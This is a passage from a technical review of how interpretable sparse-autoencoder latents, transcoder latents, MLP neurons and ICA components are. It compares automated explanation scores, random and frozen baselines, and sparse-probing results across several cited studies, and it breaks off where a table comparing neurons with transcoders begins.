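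*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives to simulation. It estimated that, with the same scorer, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. People also rated how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so automated scores match human judgement only loosely.

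The scoring methods also use different scales. A useless description should score about 0 in simulation, but about 50% in detection if the unit is active on half of the passages. Random guessing scores 20% in an intruder test with five passages. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparison with others from the same protocol.

### How strong activations flatter a polysemantic unit

A neuron might respond strongly to French and more weakly to HTTP requests. Its strongest activations would all be on French, so an explainer given only those would write "French text". A test might then use four tokens: a French word, a word from an HTTP request and two unrelated words.

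True activations: (9, 4, 0, 0)

Predictions from "French text": (9, 0, 0, 0)

The correlation is 0.90, even though the description misses one of the neuron's two meanings. It would be 1 if the test contained no HTTP request, and 0.58 if the HTTP request activated the neuron as strongly as the French word did. Missing a meaning therefore lowers the simulation score only slightly when that meaning produces weak activations.

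Detection ignores activation strength, but the result still depends on which active passages the researchers choose. For example, they might rank a neuron's active passages by strength, divide them into deciles, and find that the top two contain only French while each of the other eight is a quarter French and three quarters HTTP requests. The test in this example has ten active passages and ten inactive ones, and none of the inactive ones is French.

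- If all ten active passages come from the top deciles, the scorer gets all 20 passages right, a score of 100%.
- If one comes from each decile, about four of the ten are French. The scorer gets those four and the ten inactive passages right, which is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

A neuron that responded only to French, and to all French, would score 100% both times.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAE latents. They tested more than 500 latents, each on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each activation decile. Descriptions that the explainer wrote from top examples alone were concise and specific, and they ruled out inactive passages better than descriptions based on a wider sample. But their accuracy dropped faster on weaker activations, and their average score was lower, though the wider sample sometimes led the explainer to write descriptions too broad to be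 useful.

### The early comparison in the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues made the best-known early comparison between SAE latents and other units. At every layer of the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small model, they scored 150 units of each of five types: latents from an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions, PCA components, ICA components, default basis directions and random directions. The latents scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later ones. They were level with ICA in layer 4 and barely ahead in the final layer.

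Cunningham and colleagues found that the default basis of the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons, was no more interpretable than random directions. If these coordinates have any privileged status, it apparently didn't make them easier to describe.

Half of each test set consisted of strongly activating fragments, which may have inflated the scores, so Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring with random fragments only. All scores fell considerably, but the latents still scored highest, especially in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues note that random fragments probably put latents at a disadvantage, because a sparse unit is rarely active in a sample of 640 tokens.

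It is less clear that the latents scored higher because the dictionary was overcomplete. SAEs with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well per latent as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. If latents from a dictionary that isn't overcomplete also score higher, superposition can't fully explain the advantage. Paulo and colleagues did find that larger SAEs scored higher, but they used much larger dictionaries and models.

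The ICA baseline may have been weak. Liu and Han note that Cunningham and colleagues used an unoptimised standard implementation, which often fails to converge on language-model activations. When Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million raw activations per layer of GPT-2 Small, only 2 of the 12 layers met the strict convergence criterion. Scaling the activation vectors to equal length and accepting a fit once most components had settled raised this to 10. Nobody has shown that poor convergence affected the Pythia-70M result, but ICA came closest to the SAE even without optimisation.

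In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compared MLP neurons with latents from SAEs that had as many latents as the MLP had neurons. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, with the early layers as the main exception. The protocol skips any unit with too few active fragments, so the average covers only the latents that were active enough. These results favour the scored latents over neurons, but they don't show that an overcomplete dictionary of the MLP worked.

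### Neurons against latents

Using their newer protocols, Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored significantly higher than neurons. Keeping only the top k neurons on each token improved the neurons' scores, but they remained significantly below the latents'. The site also had some effect, as SAEs trained on the residual stream scored slightly higher than SAEs trained on the MLP output.

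*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* draws a more favourable conclusion about neurons. Ye and colleagues used SAEBench, a standard set of tests for dictionaries, to compare the neurons of five models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M) with public SAEs trained on the MLP output and, where available, with transcoders. The main comparison covered Gemma 2 2B, whose SAEs had about 16,000 latents, and Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs had about 32,000.

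The explanation score in SAEBench is a form of detection. The other measures cover several properties:

- Absorption is the extent to which other units stand in for the main unit for a simple concept, here the first letter of a word.
- Sparse probing predicts a labelled concept from a few units.
- RAVEL edits one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of Japan. Isolation is how often the other attributes stay the same, and causality is how often the intended one changes.
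- Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few units stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession.

The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B first, then for a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Ye and colleagues had no transcoder for Llama.

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top-10 neurons | Neurons of an untrained model |
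|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.782 / 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.710 / 0.751 | 0.772 / 0.807 | 0.679 / 0.656 |
| Variance explained | 0.699 / 0.594 | 0.637 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.160 / 0.238 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Share of units ever active | 0.988 / 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.984 / 0.992 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 / 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.007 / 0.002 |
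| Sparse probing | 0.846 / 0.879 | 0.854 | 0.827 / 0.876 | 0.768 / 0.832 | 0.798 / 0.837 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 / 0.993 | 0.940 | 0.952 / 0.955 | 0.943 / 0.954 | – |
| RAVEL causality | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 / 0.007 | 0.009 / 0.006 | – |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 / 0.219 | 0.104 | 0.041 / 0.048 | 0.045 / 0.030 | 0.004 / 0.053 |

With all neurons included, the SAE's explanation score is higher than the neurons' by 0.072 on Gemma and 0.066 on Llama. Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token reduces this gap to 0.010 on both models. The neurons and their weights are the same in both cases, so about 85% of the gap comes from the neurons' many small activations, not from the choice of directions. Rescaling the activations by the length of each neuron's down-projection column makes almost no difference.

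But the near-tie depends on a very small k. The public SAEs for Gemma have about 100 active latents per token, whereas pruning leaves ten neurons. Those ten neurons explain only 16% of the variance in the MLP output, against 70% for the SAE. When Ye and colleagues increased k on Gemma, sparse probing improved but the explanation score fell. The SAE's lead in explanation score would therefore probably be larger than 0.010 at equal L0.

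The absolute scores are hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues report that the scorer was given 14 texts for each unit, exactly two of which activated it. A scorer that labelled every text inactive would therefore score 12/14, or 0.857, which is higher than any explanation score in the table. With four active texts, the same strategy would score 0.714, almost exactly the score of all neurons on Gemma. The explanation scores also have wide reported uncertainties, roughly ±0.25, and even neurons in an untrained model score 0.66 to 0.68.

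On the other measures, neurons do clearly better on absorption, and SAE latents do clearly better on spurious correlation removal, where they score about four times as high as all neurons. Ye and colleagues call the SAE's advantages slight and warn that the removal score can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units they delete. They consider RAVEL more reliable, and on it the SAE leads by 0.03 to 0.04 on the isolation score, while the causality score is close to zero for every type of unit.

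One of the researchers also labelled 50 randomly chosen units of each type from Gemma 2 2B by hand, without being told the type. For each unit, the researcher read the ten texts that activated it most strongly and chose one of three labels: superficial (such as a particular word or punctuation mark), conceptual or uninterpretable.

| Unit | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
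| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The annotator could make sense of 15 of the 50 SAE latents, 14 of the ordinary neurons and 18 of the top-10 neurons. Only transcoder latents did clearly better, with 27, and most of their advantage came from superficial patterns. SAE latents look much less interpretable here than an explanation score of 0.78 suggests. However, these results are one person's judgement of one layer, and the blinding was imperfect. In a separate task, an annotator who had practised on labelled examples correctly identified ordinary neurons 86% of the time from the size and spread of their activations, compared with 13% to 28% for the other types.

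Methods with similar scores can find different units. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' down columns with the transcoder's decoder directions. They found that 5.7% of neurons had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 41% had none above 0.3. In hand-labelled samples, 23 of 50 matched units, 9 of 50 unmatched neurons and 20 of the unmatched transcoder latents were interpretable. The neurons that are easiest to describe may therefore be those that a transcoder also tends to learn.

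Shabalin and Piotrowski's sorting test helps to explain why Paulo and colleagues found that neurons scored clearly below latents, while Ye and colleagues found almost no gap. The test compared neurons split by sign with latents from a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Neurons scored about as well as latents when the passages came only from a unit's strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further than the latents' when the passages came from the whole range. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's wider range of activations forms several coherent clusters, as in the simple case of the imaginary neuron that responds to French and HTTP requests.

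The detection and fuzzing tests of Paulo and colleagues sample from all ten deciles, so they include the weaker activations, where neurons score badly. Ye and colleagues kept only ten neurons per token, which removes most of those activations before the test. This difference in sampling is a likely explanation for the studies' disagreement, but it is unproven because they also used different models, judges and values of k. Ye and colleagues also count a neuron as active only when its activation is positive, so their method doesn't describe the negative activations of gated neurons.

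These results suggest that an analyst can often describe what a neuron's strongest activations have in common, but that such descriptions are less likely to hold for weaker activations in neurons than in latents.

### SAEs against transcoders

The human labels favoured transcoders over SAEs, and Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found the same with automated scores. They trained both kinds of dictionary on the same data, with the MLP output as the target for each. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the layer's input directly to its output:

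ST(x) = D TopK(E x + b) + S x + c

The first term is an ordinary TopK transcoder. The new term, S x, reproduces the part of the layer's computation that a single linear map can copy, leaving the rest to the latents.

For each dictionary, they tested about 500 latents with detection and fuzzing, using 50 passages that did not activate the latent and 50 that did, drawn from ten levels of activation. Simulation takes more compute, so they tested only 50 latents with it. The loss increase is how much worse the model predicts text when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. Each table cell gives the values for the SAE, transcoder and skip transcoder, in that order. A dash means they reported no value.

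| Model | Latents | k | Simulation | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 0.28 / 0.46 / 0.47 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.30 / – / 0.42 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.35 / – / 0.51 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
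| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 0.34 / – / 0.44 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 0.35 / – / 0.44 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

Skip transcoders beat SAEs on every measure in all five comparisons. Plain transcoders also had higher explanation scores than SAEs, but they increased the loss more in both comparisons. Transcoder descriptions lost accuracy more slowly as activations weakened. This matters more than a high score on top examples, because neuron descriptions become less accurate on weak activations.

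The advantage in fuzzing is about 11 or 12 percentage points on Pythia-160M with k = 32 and on Pythia-410M, but only 4.1 points on Gemma 2 2B. Ye and colleagues found nearly equal explanation scores on Gemma 2 2B, 0.790 for the transcoder and 0.782 for the SAE. Their dictionaries were narrower, had more active latents per token and had no skip connection, and any of these differences could explain the smaller gap.

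An SAE latent here reads the MLP output, while a transcoder latent reads the MLP input, so the comparison changes the site as well as the training objective. Patterns in the text may be easier to recognise before the layer has transformed them. The skip connection is a dense linear map with no description, and part of the layer's computation passes through it instead of through the latents that the scores cover. Paulo and colleagues' comparison of dictionaries also includes no neurons, so it doesn't measure how far transcoder latents are ahead of neurons under the same protocol.

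### What else raises or lowers a score

All of these protocols test what activates a unit, but some units are easier to describe by what they do. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it follows no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. They devised intervention scoring, which measures how well a description fits the text the model writes when the latent is activated artificially. In one late layer, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the SAE's lead shrinks in later layers because units there are closer to the model's output and easier to describe by their effects. Low scores for late-layer neurons may have the same cause.

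The amount of context a unit depends on also matters. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a direction needs before it activates, and found that less Gaussian directions tended to need less. Such directions are easier to explain from top examples. Cunningham and colleagues had similarly found a weak positive correlation between a latent's kurtosis and its explanation score. Explanation scores may therefore favour units that respond to single words over units that track something across a paragraph, regardless of which kind the model relies on more.

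A low score can also result from a weak explainer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, replaced one-shot descriptions with an agent that proposes competing hypotheses and tests them on prompts it designs. The agent's descriptions were better than one-shot descriptions for Gemma 2 models and for MLP neurons in transformers with sparse weights. If polysemantic units benefit more from repeated testing, one-shot scores exaggerate how far neurons lag behind, but a comparison of those benefits is still missing.

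Explanation scores are also a weak guide to which units are useful for changing a model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on the residual streams of three models. They compared each SAE's explanation score with how well its latents steered the model's writing towards a concept. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among latents they selected for a large effect on the model's next-token predictions, the correlation was about zero.

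### Human labels for ICA components

In 2023, ICA did better than the other alternatives to the SAE, and Liu and Han have since examined its components by hand. They built a browser that shows where each component is active. They also annotated residual-stream components from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, including a random sample. The annotators looked at both positive and negative scores when necessary, and experts then checked the labels. Liu and Han report readable patterns that range from word forms and local grammar to phrase templates, long-range repetition and discourse structure.

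This is good evidence that ICA finds interpretable directions without a trained dictionary, but an agreement rate on selected labels can't be compared with an automated score. If annotators look at 100 random components and feel confident about 60 of them, and a second person agrees with 57 of those labels, the agreement rate is 95%, but only 57% of the components have a confirmed label. An automated average would include the 40 components the annotators weren't confident about, and their low scores would pull it down.

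The tasks also differ. A person checking a label judges whether it fits the examples shown, while a detection scorer must use the label to separate new active passages from inactive ones. A label that fits every strong example can still fail on weaker ones. To rank ICA components against SAE latents, the same annotators would have to label random samples of both from the same layer, without knowing which was which. Adding the neurons to this comparison would require fitting ICA to the MLP activations instead.

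## Evidence from random and frozen baselines

An explanation score of 0.8 is informative only if units that reflect nothing the model has learned would score lower. A null baseline measures how such units score. Researchers randomise one part of the procedure, keep the rest, and repeat the test. If the score hardly changes, it must depend mostly on what stayed the same, such as the sparsity of the units, the size of the dictionary or the statistics of the text.

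Baselines that randomise the dictionary directions test whether the learned directions matter, while baselines that randomise the model's weights test whether the model's training matters. Most studies with these baselines use SAEs on the residual stream, so they provide only indirect evidence about MLP neurons and transcoders.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B while holding part of each SAE at or near random values. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, 32 times the dimension of the residual stream. There were three variants:

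- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts the encoder.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder trains freely.

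The table gives averages over three runs at an L0 of 160, first for BatchTopK SAEs (which apply the top-k limit to a whole batch of tokens) and then for JumpReLU SAEs. Random guessing scores 0.5 on probing.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with 1 latent | Probing with 5 latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 / 0.852 | 0.721 / 0.704 | 0.849 / 0.843 | 0.720 / 0.722 |
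| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 / 0.789 | 0.659 / 0.672 | 0.723 / 0.735 | 0.728 / 0.739 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 / 0.578 | 0.692 / 0.694 | 0.797 / 0.790 | 0.554 / 0.551 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 / 0.609 | 0.638 / 0.635 | 0.731 / 0.747 | 0.641 / 0.623 |

Korznikov and colleagues scored explanations for 200 latents sampled from each SAE, testing each description on 50 active and 50 inactive passages. The trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. About 30% of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7, even though their encoder directions were random.

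Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on all four kinds of measure, but their results support a weaker claim. The trained SAEs leave 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% for the soft-frozen decoder and 39% to 53% for the other two baselines. The headline comparison also uses the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for the rest, and no single baseline comes close on every measure. If only 30% of frozen-encoder latents score above 0.7, most also fall well short of the trained average.

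Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-latent probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. Each variant had only three runs, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen variant scores closest to the trained SAE on most measures, but it is also the least random. Let r be a latent's starting direction and t any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The constraint allows the latent to move to

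d = 0.8 r + 0.6 t,

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with t. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore point towards a feature about 30 times more closely than chance.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any starting direction lies within 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so soft-frozen latents almost certainly can't match an arbitrary feature closely, although a partial match is still possible. They also tried tighter constraints on BatchTopK SAEs. The last row below is the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. The frozen decoder in the previous table instead had directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations.

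| Minimum similarity to start | Greatest similarity to a perpendicular direction | Variance explained | Probing with 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Variance explained and causal editing performance drop most in the last step, when the decoder goes from soft-frozen to fully frozen. Even small changes from the random initialisation evidently improve the results, so the soft-frozen variant is better described as a restricted SAE than as a random one.

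The encoder also trains freely in both decoder variants, and some scores depend only on the encoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so each latent kept its encoder but wrote another latent's direction. The explanation score stayed at 0.790 and probing accuracy barely changed, while the causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Only the frozen encoder is therefore a real null baseline for explanation scores and probing. A neuron's explanation score likewise doesn't depend on its down column.

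Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, setting its threshold so that its L0 matched the trained SAE's value of about 125. It scored below the trained SAE on all six measures:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets or fewer | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
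| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

(Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting a few latents damages a classifier for one class, such as a profession, more than classifiers for related classes.)

The random SAE's explanation score is close to the 0.66 to 0.68 that Ye and colleagues found for the neurons of untrained models. Most of a typical score on this benchmark can therefore be reached without learned directions, and differences between units are limited to roughly the top 0.1.

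### Recovering known features

A real model's features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made an average of 20 features active in each vector. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

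When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and the BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

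This test is demanding because the artificial data has only 100 dimensions. By the rough estimate k log(n/k), that is about how many it takes to identify 20 active features out of 3,200, even when the directions are known. TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency version is solvable, but a real layer may be less crowded, and its features are probably not independent. On another synthetic benchmark, with correlated and hierarchical features, TopK again did best, while the other designs again explained much of the variance but recovered the features poorly. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where its frozen variants were also competitive with the trained SAE.

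An SAE can explain about 70% of the variance while missing most of the data's underlying features. So if a dictionary reconstructs a layer better than k neurons do, its latents aren't necessarily better units.

### SAEs for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs normally, with k = 32, on the residual streams of Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared several versions:

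- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model after replacing its weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the token embeddings
- a control, the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs

In the control, the same word has no consistent representation, so there is little for a description to capture.

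They scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. The control scored close to chance, while the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. The gap between random and trained models was wider in the smallest model and narrowed in larger ones. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.)

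The latents' activating examples help to explain this. One latent from a model at initialisation activated on the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. Another, from a model with random weights and embeddings, activated on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Either latent is easy to describe accurately because random weights still give each token a consistent vector. The score correctly reflects that the latent is predictable, but the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the model learned.

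Heap and colleagues suggest a simple reason why this structure survives. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse vector of features. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

W x = (W D) z,

which has the same sparse features along different directions. In their toy experiments, passing data through a random two-layer MLP even made it easier to reconstruct sparsely. They leave open which effect dominates in random transformers.

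They did find a measure that separated the models. For each latent, let pₜ be the share of its activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

is zero for a latent that is active on a single token and log n for one that is equally active on n tokens. In trained models, entropy rose through the layers. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Only trained models had many latents that were both spread over different tokens and easy to explain. High entropy isn't enough on its own, since the control's latents had high entropy and poor explanations.

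Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned computation. They don't conclude that SAE latents are meaningless. Latents from a random model and a trained model can have the same average score while tracking different things, so equal averages don't show that the latents are alike.

### What the audit changes about rankings

A measure that separates trained units from random ones may still fail to rank two sets of trained units. Chanin tested six SAEBench measures for this problem by repeating them with new random seeds, following them during SAE training and, where possible, checking them against known features in synthetic data.

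Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal both failed badly, and Chanin recommends using neither. Targeted probe perturbation had essentially no correlation with the quality of the learned directions at its standard setting, which deletes ten latents. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and it tended to give better SAEs lower scores when deleting 50 or more latents. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both measures fell as training progressed.

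This weakens one of the clearest results in favour of SAE latents over neurons, their large lead on spurious correlation removal in Ye and colleagues' comparison. The lead may reflect a real difference, but this benchmark isn't reliable enough to show that.

Repeating an evaluation on the same SAE also changes the score slightly. From five repeats, Chanin estimated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real. The threshold was 0.016 for explanation scores over 1,000 latents, 0.012 for probing with five latents, and 0.035 for probing with one. Ye and colleagues' gap of 0.010 between SAE latents and the top ten neurons is below the explanation threshold, as is the gap of 0.008 between the transcoder and the SAE. The gap of about 0.07 between SAE latents and all neurons is well above it. These thresholds come from a residual-stream SAE, so they are only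 a rough guide for MLP units.

Similar dictionaries are even harder to rank. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three random seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance: four reconstruction measures, two versions of probing with 113 datasets, and one RAVEL score, but not the explanation score. On several other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. The measures agreed moderately when ranking very different SAEs (average correlation 0.44), but hardly at all when ranking similar ones (0.08).

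Probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure overall. Chanin could not check explanation scores or RAVEL against known features because both need real language. Their low noise therefore doesn't show that they measure the right thing.

### The controls that neurons and ICA need

Neurons and ICA components need null baselines as much as dictionaries do. For neurons, the natural baseline is a random rotation of the MLP activations, which preserves the information and the number of units. If neurons are easier to explain than the rotated coordinates, the neuron axes matter.

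Rotation also removes sparsity. If only one of 10,240 neurons is active, one coordinate holds all of the vector's squared length. After a random rotation, the coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian, and the 64 largest hold only about 6% of the squared length. Comparing neurons with dense rotated coordinates would therefore mix the effects of direction and sparsity. Keeping the k largest values in both bases equalises L0, though the rotated units will still reconstruct the layer less well.

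The random directions that Cunningham and colleagues scored in the residual stream show how a baseline can be less sparse than SAE latents. If a direction's values are spread evenly around zero, setting the negative ones to zero leaves it active on about half of all tokens, far more often than a typical SAE latent. Sparsity can affect both the average explanation score and how well scores correlate with steering performance. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.54 between the two among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but no significant correlation among those with an L0 of 160 or above.

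The number of units matters most when a test selects the best ones. If the correlations between a concept and m unrelated units were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the largest correlation would grow roughly as √(2 log m). Going from 2,304 ICA components to 73,728 latents would raise it by about 20%. A larger dictionary can therefore gain a modest advantage in single-unit probing just because it has more candidates.

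For ICA, the closest null baseline keeps the whitening step and replaces the fitted rotation with a random one. Both versions have the same number of components and reconstruct the data equally well, so any difference in scores must come from the search for non-Gaussian directions. Analysts could also fit ICA to a transformer with random weights. Random weights preserve patterns tied to single tokens, so ICA might find readable components there too. This control would show how many of the word-form components that Liu and Han labelled depend on training.

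The following studies ran these controls or something close to them:

| Control | What it isolates | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions or a random rotation | Whether the chosen axes matter | Cunningham and colleagues, with random directions in the residual stream |
| Equal L0 | Direction, separately from sparsity | Korznikov and colleagues and Chanin, for random or frozen SAEs; Ye and colleagues made neurons sparse, but with a much lower L0 than their SAEs |
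| Equal number of units | Direction, separately from dictionary size | Korznikov and colleagues and Chanin, for SAEs; Cunningham and colleagues, for MLP neurons and SAE latents |
| Untrained or random model | What the model's training adds | Heap and colleagues, for SAEs; Ye and colleagues, for neurons |

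## Evidence from labelled concepts: probing and targeted edits

In tests with labelled concepts, people label a set of texts, for instance by topic, and researchers then look for units that track the labels. This reverses the order used for explanation scores, where researchers start with a unit and look for a description that fits it. Probing measures how well a few units identify the concept. In targeted edits, researchers change those units and measure whether the effect is limited to the concept.

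### How sparse probing works

AG News is a collection of news articles sorted into topics, one of which is "World". Liu and Han use it to illustrate sparse probing, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on the labelled articles and record the activation of every unit at the chosen site. Some researchers average each unit over the whole text, and others use only the last token.
2. Compute a contrast score for each unit i: sᵢ = |mean activation on World articles − mean activation on other articles|.
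3. Keep the k units with the highest scores and fit a logistic regression to their activations.
4. Test the resulting classifier, called a probe, on new articles.

If one unit averages 2.0 on World articles and 0.3 on the others, its score is 1.7. A unit that averages 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.1. With k = 1, the probe uses only the first unit.

The test can distinguish one set of units from another only if k is small. A complete rotation keeps all the information in a vector, so an unregularised linear probe with access to every component performs equally well on PCA components, ICA components and the raw coordinates. With k = 1 or k = 16, the probe's performance depends on whether the information about World news is concentrated in a few units.

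Many of the results below use AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### SAE latents against ordinary classifiers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers built on SAE latents improve on those a practitioner would otherwise use. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another. Their main experiments used the last token's residual-stream vector in Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from public SAEs. The alternatives were logistic regression, regression on PCA components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the raw vector.

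For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They chose on validation data because trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score would favour SAEs by luck. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower with SAE probes included than without them.

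SAE probes didn't help when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong and when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest may be due to a weak baseline. The study took the maximum of each SAE latent and each raw residual-stream coordinate over all the tokens in a text, but the maxima of raw coordinates are not very informative. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on the SAE maxima with last-token baselines, the SAE probes did better 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% against a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to.

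These results count against SAEs as a tool for building classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about whether SAE latents are good units of analysis. Logistic regression fits a new direction to each task, whereas an SAE's latents are fixed before anyone chooses the task. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They also did not test MLP neurons.

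### Neurons against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to the MLP, running the 113 tasks on neurons split by sign and on public transcoders for eight models. They probed every layer and reported the best one for each task. Each AUC cell in the table gives the neurons' AUC first and the transcoder's second. Either one wins a task if its AUC is higher by more than 0.005.

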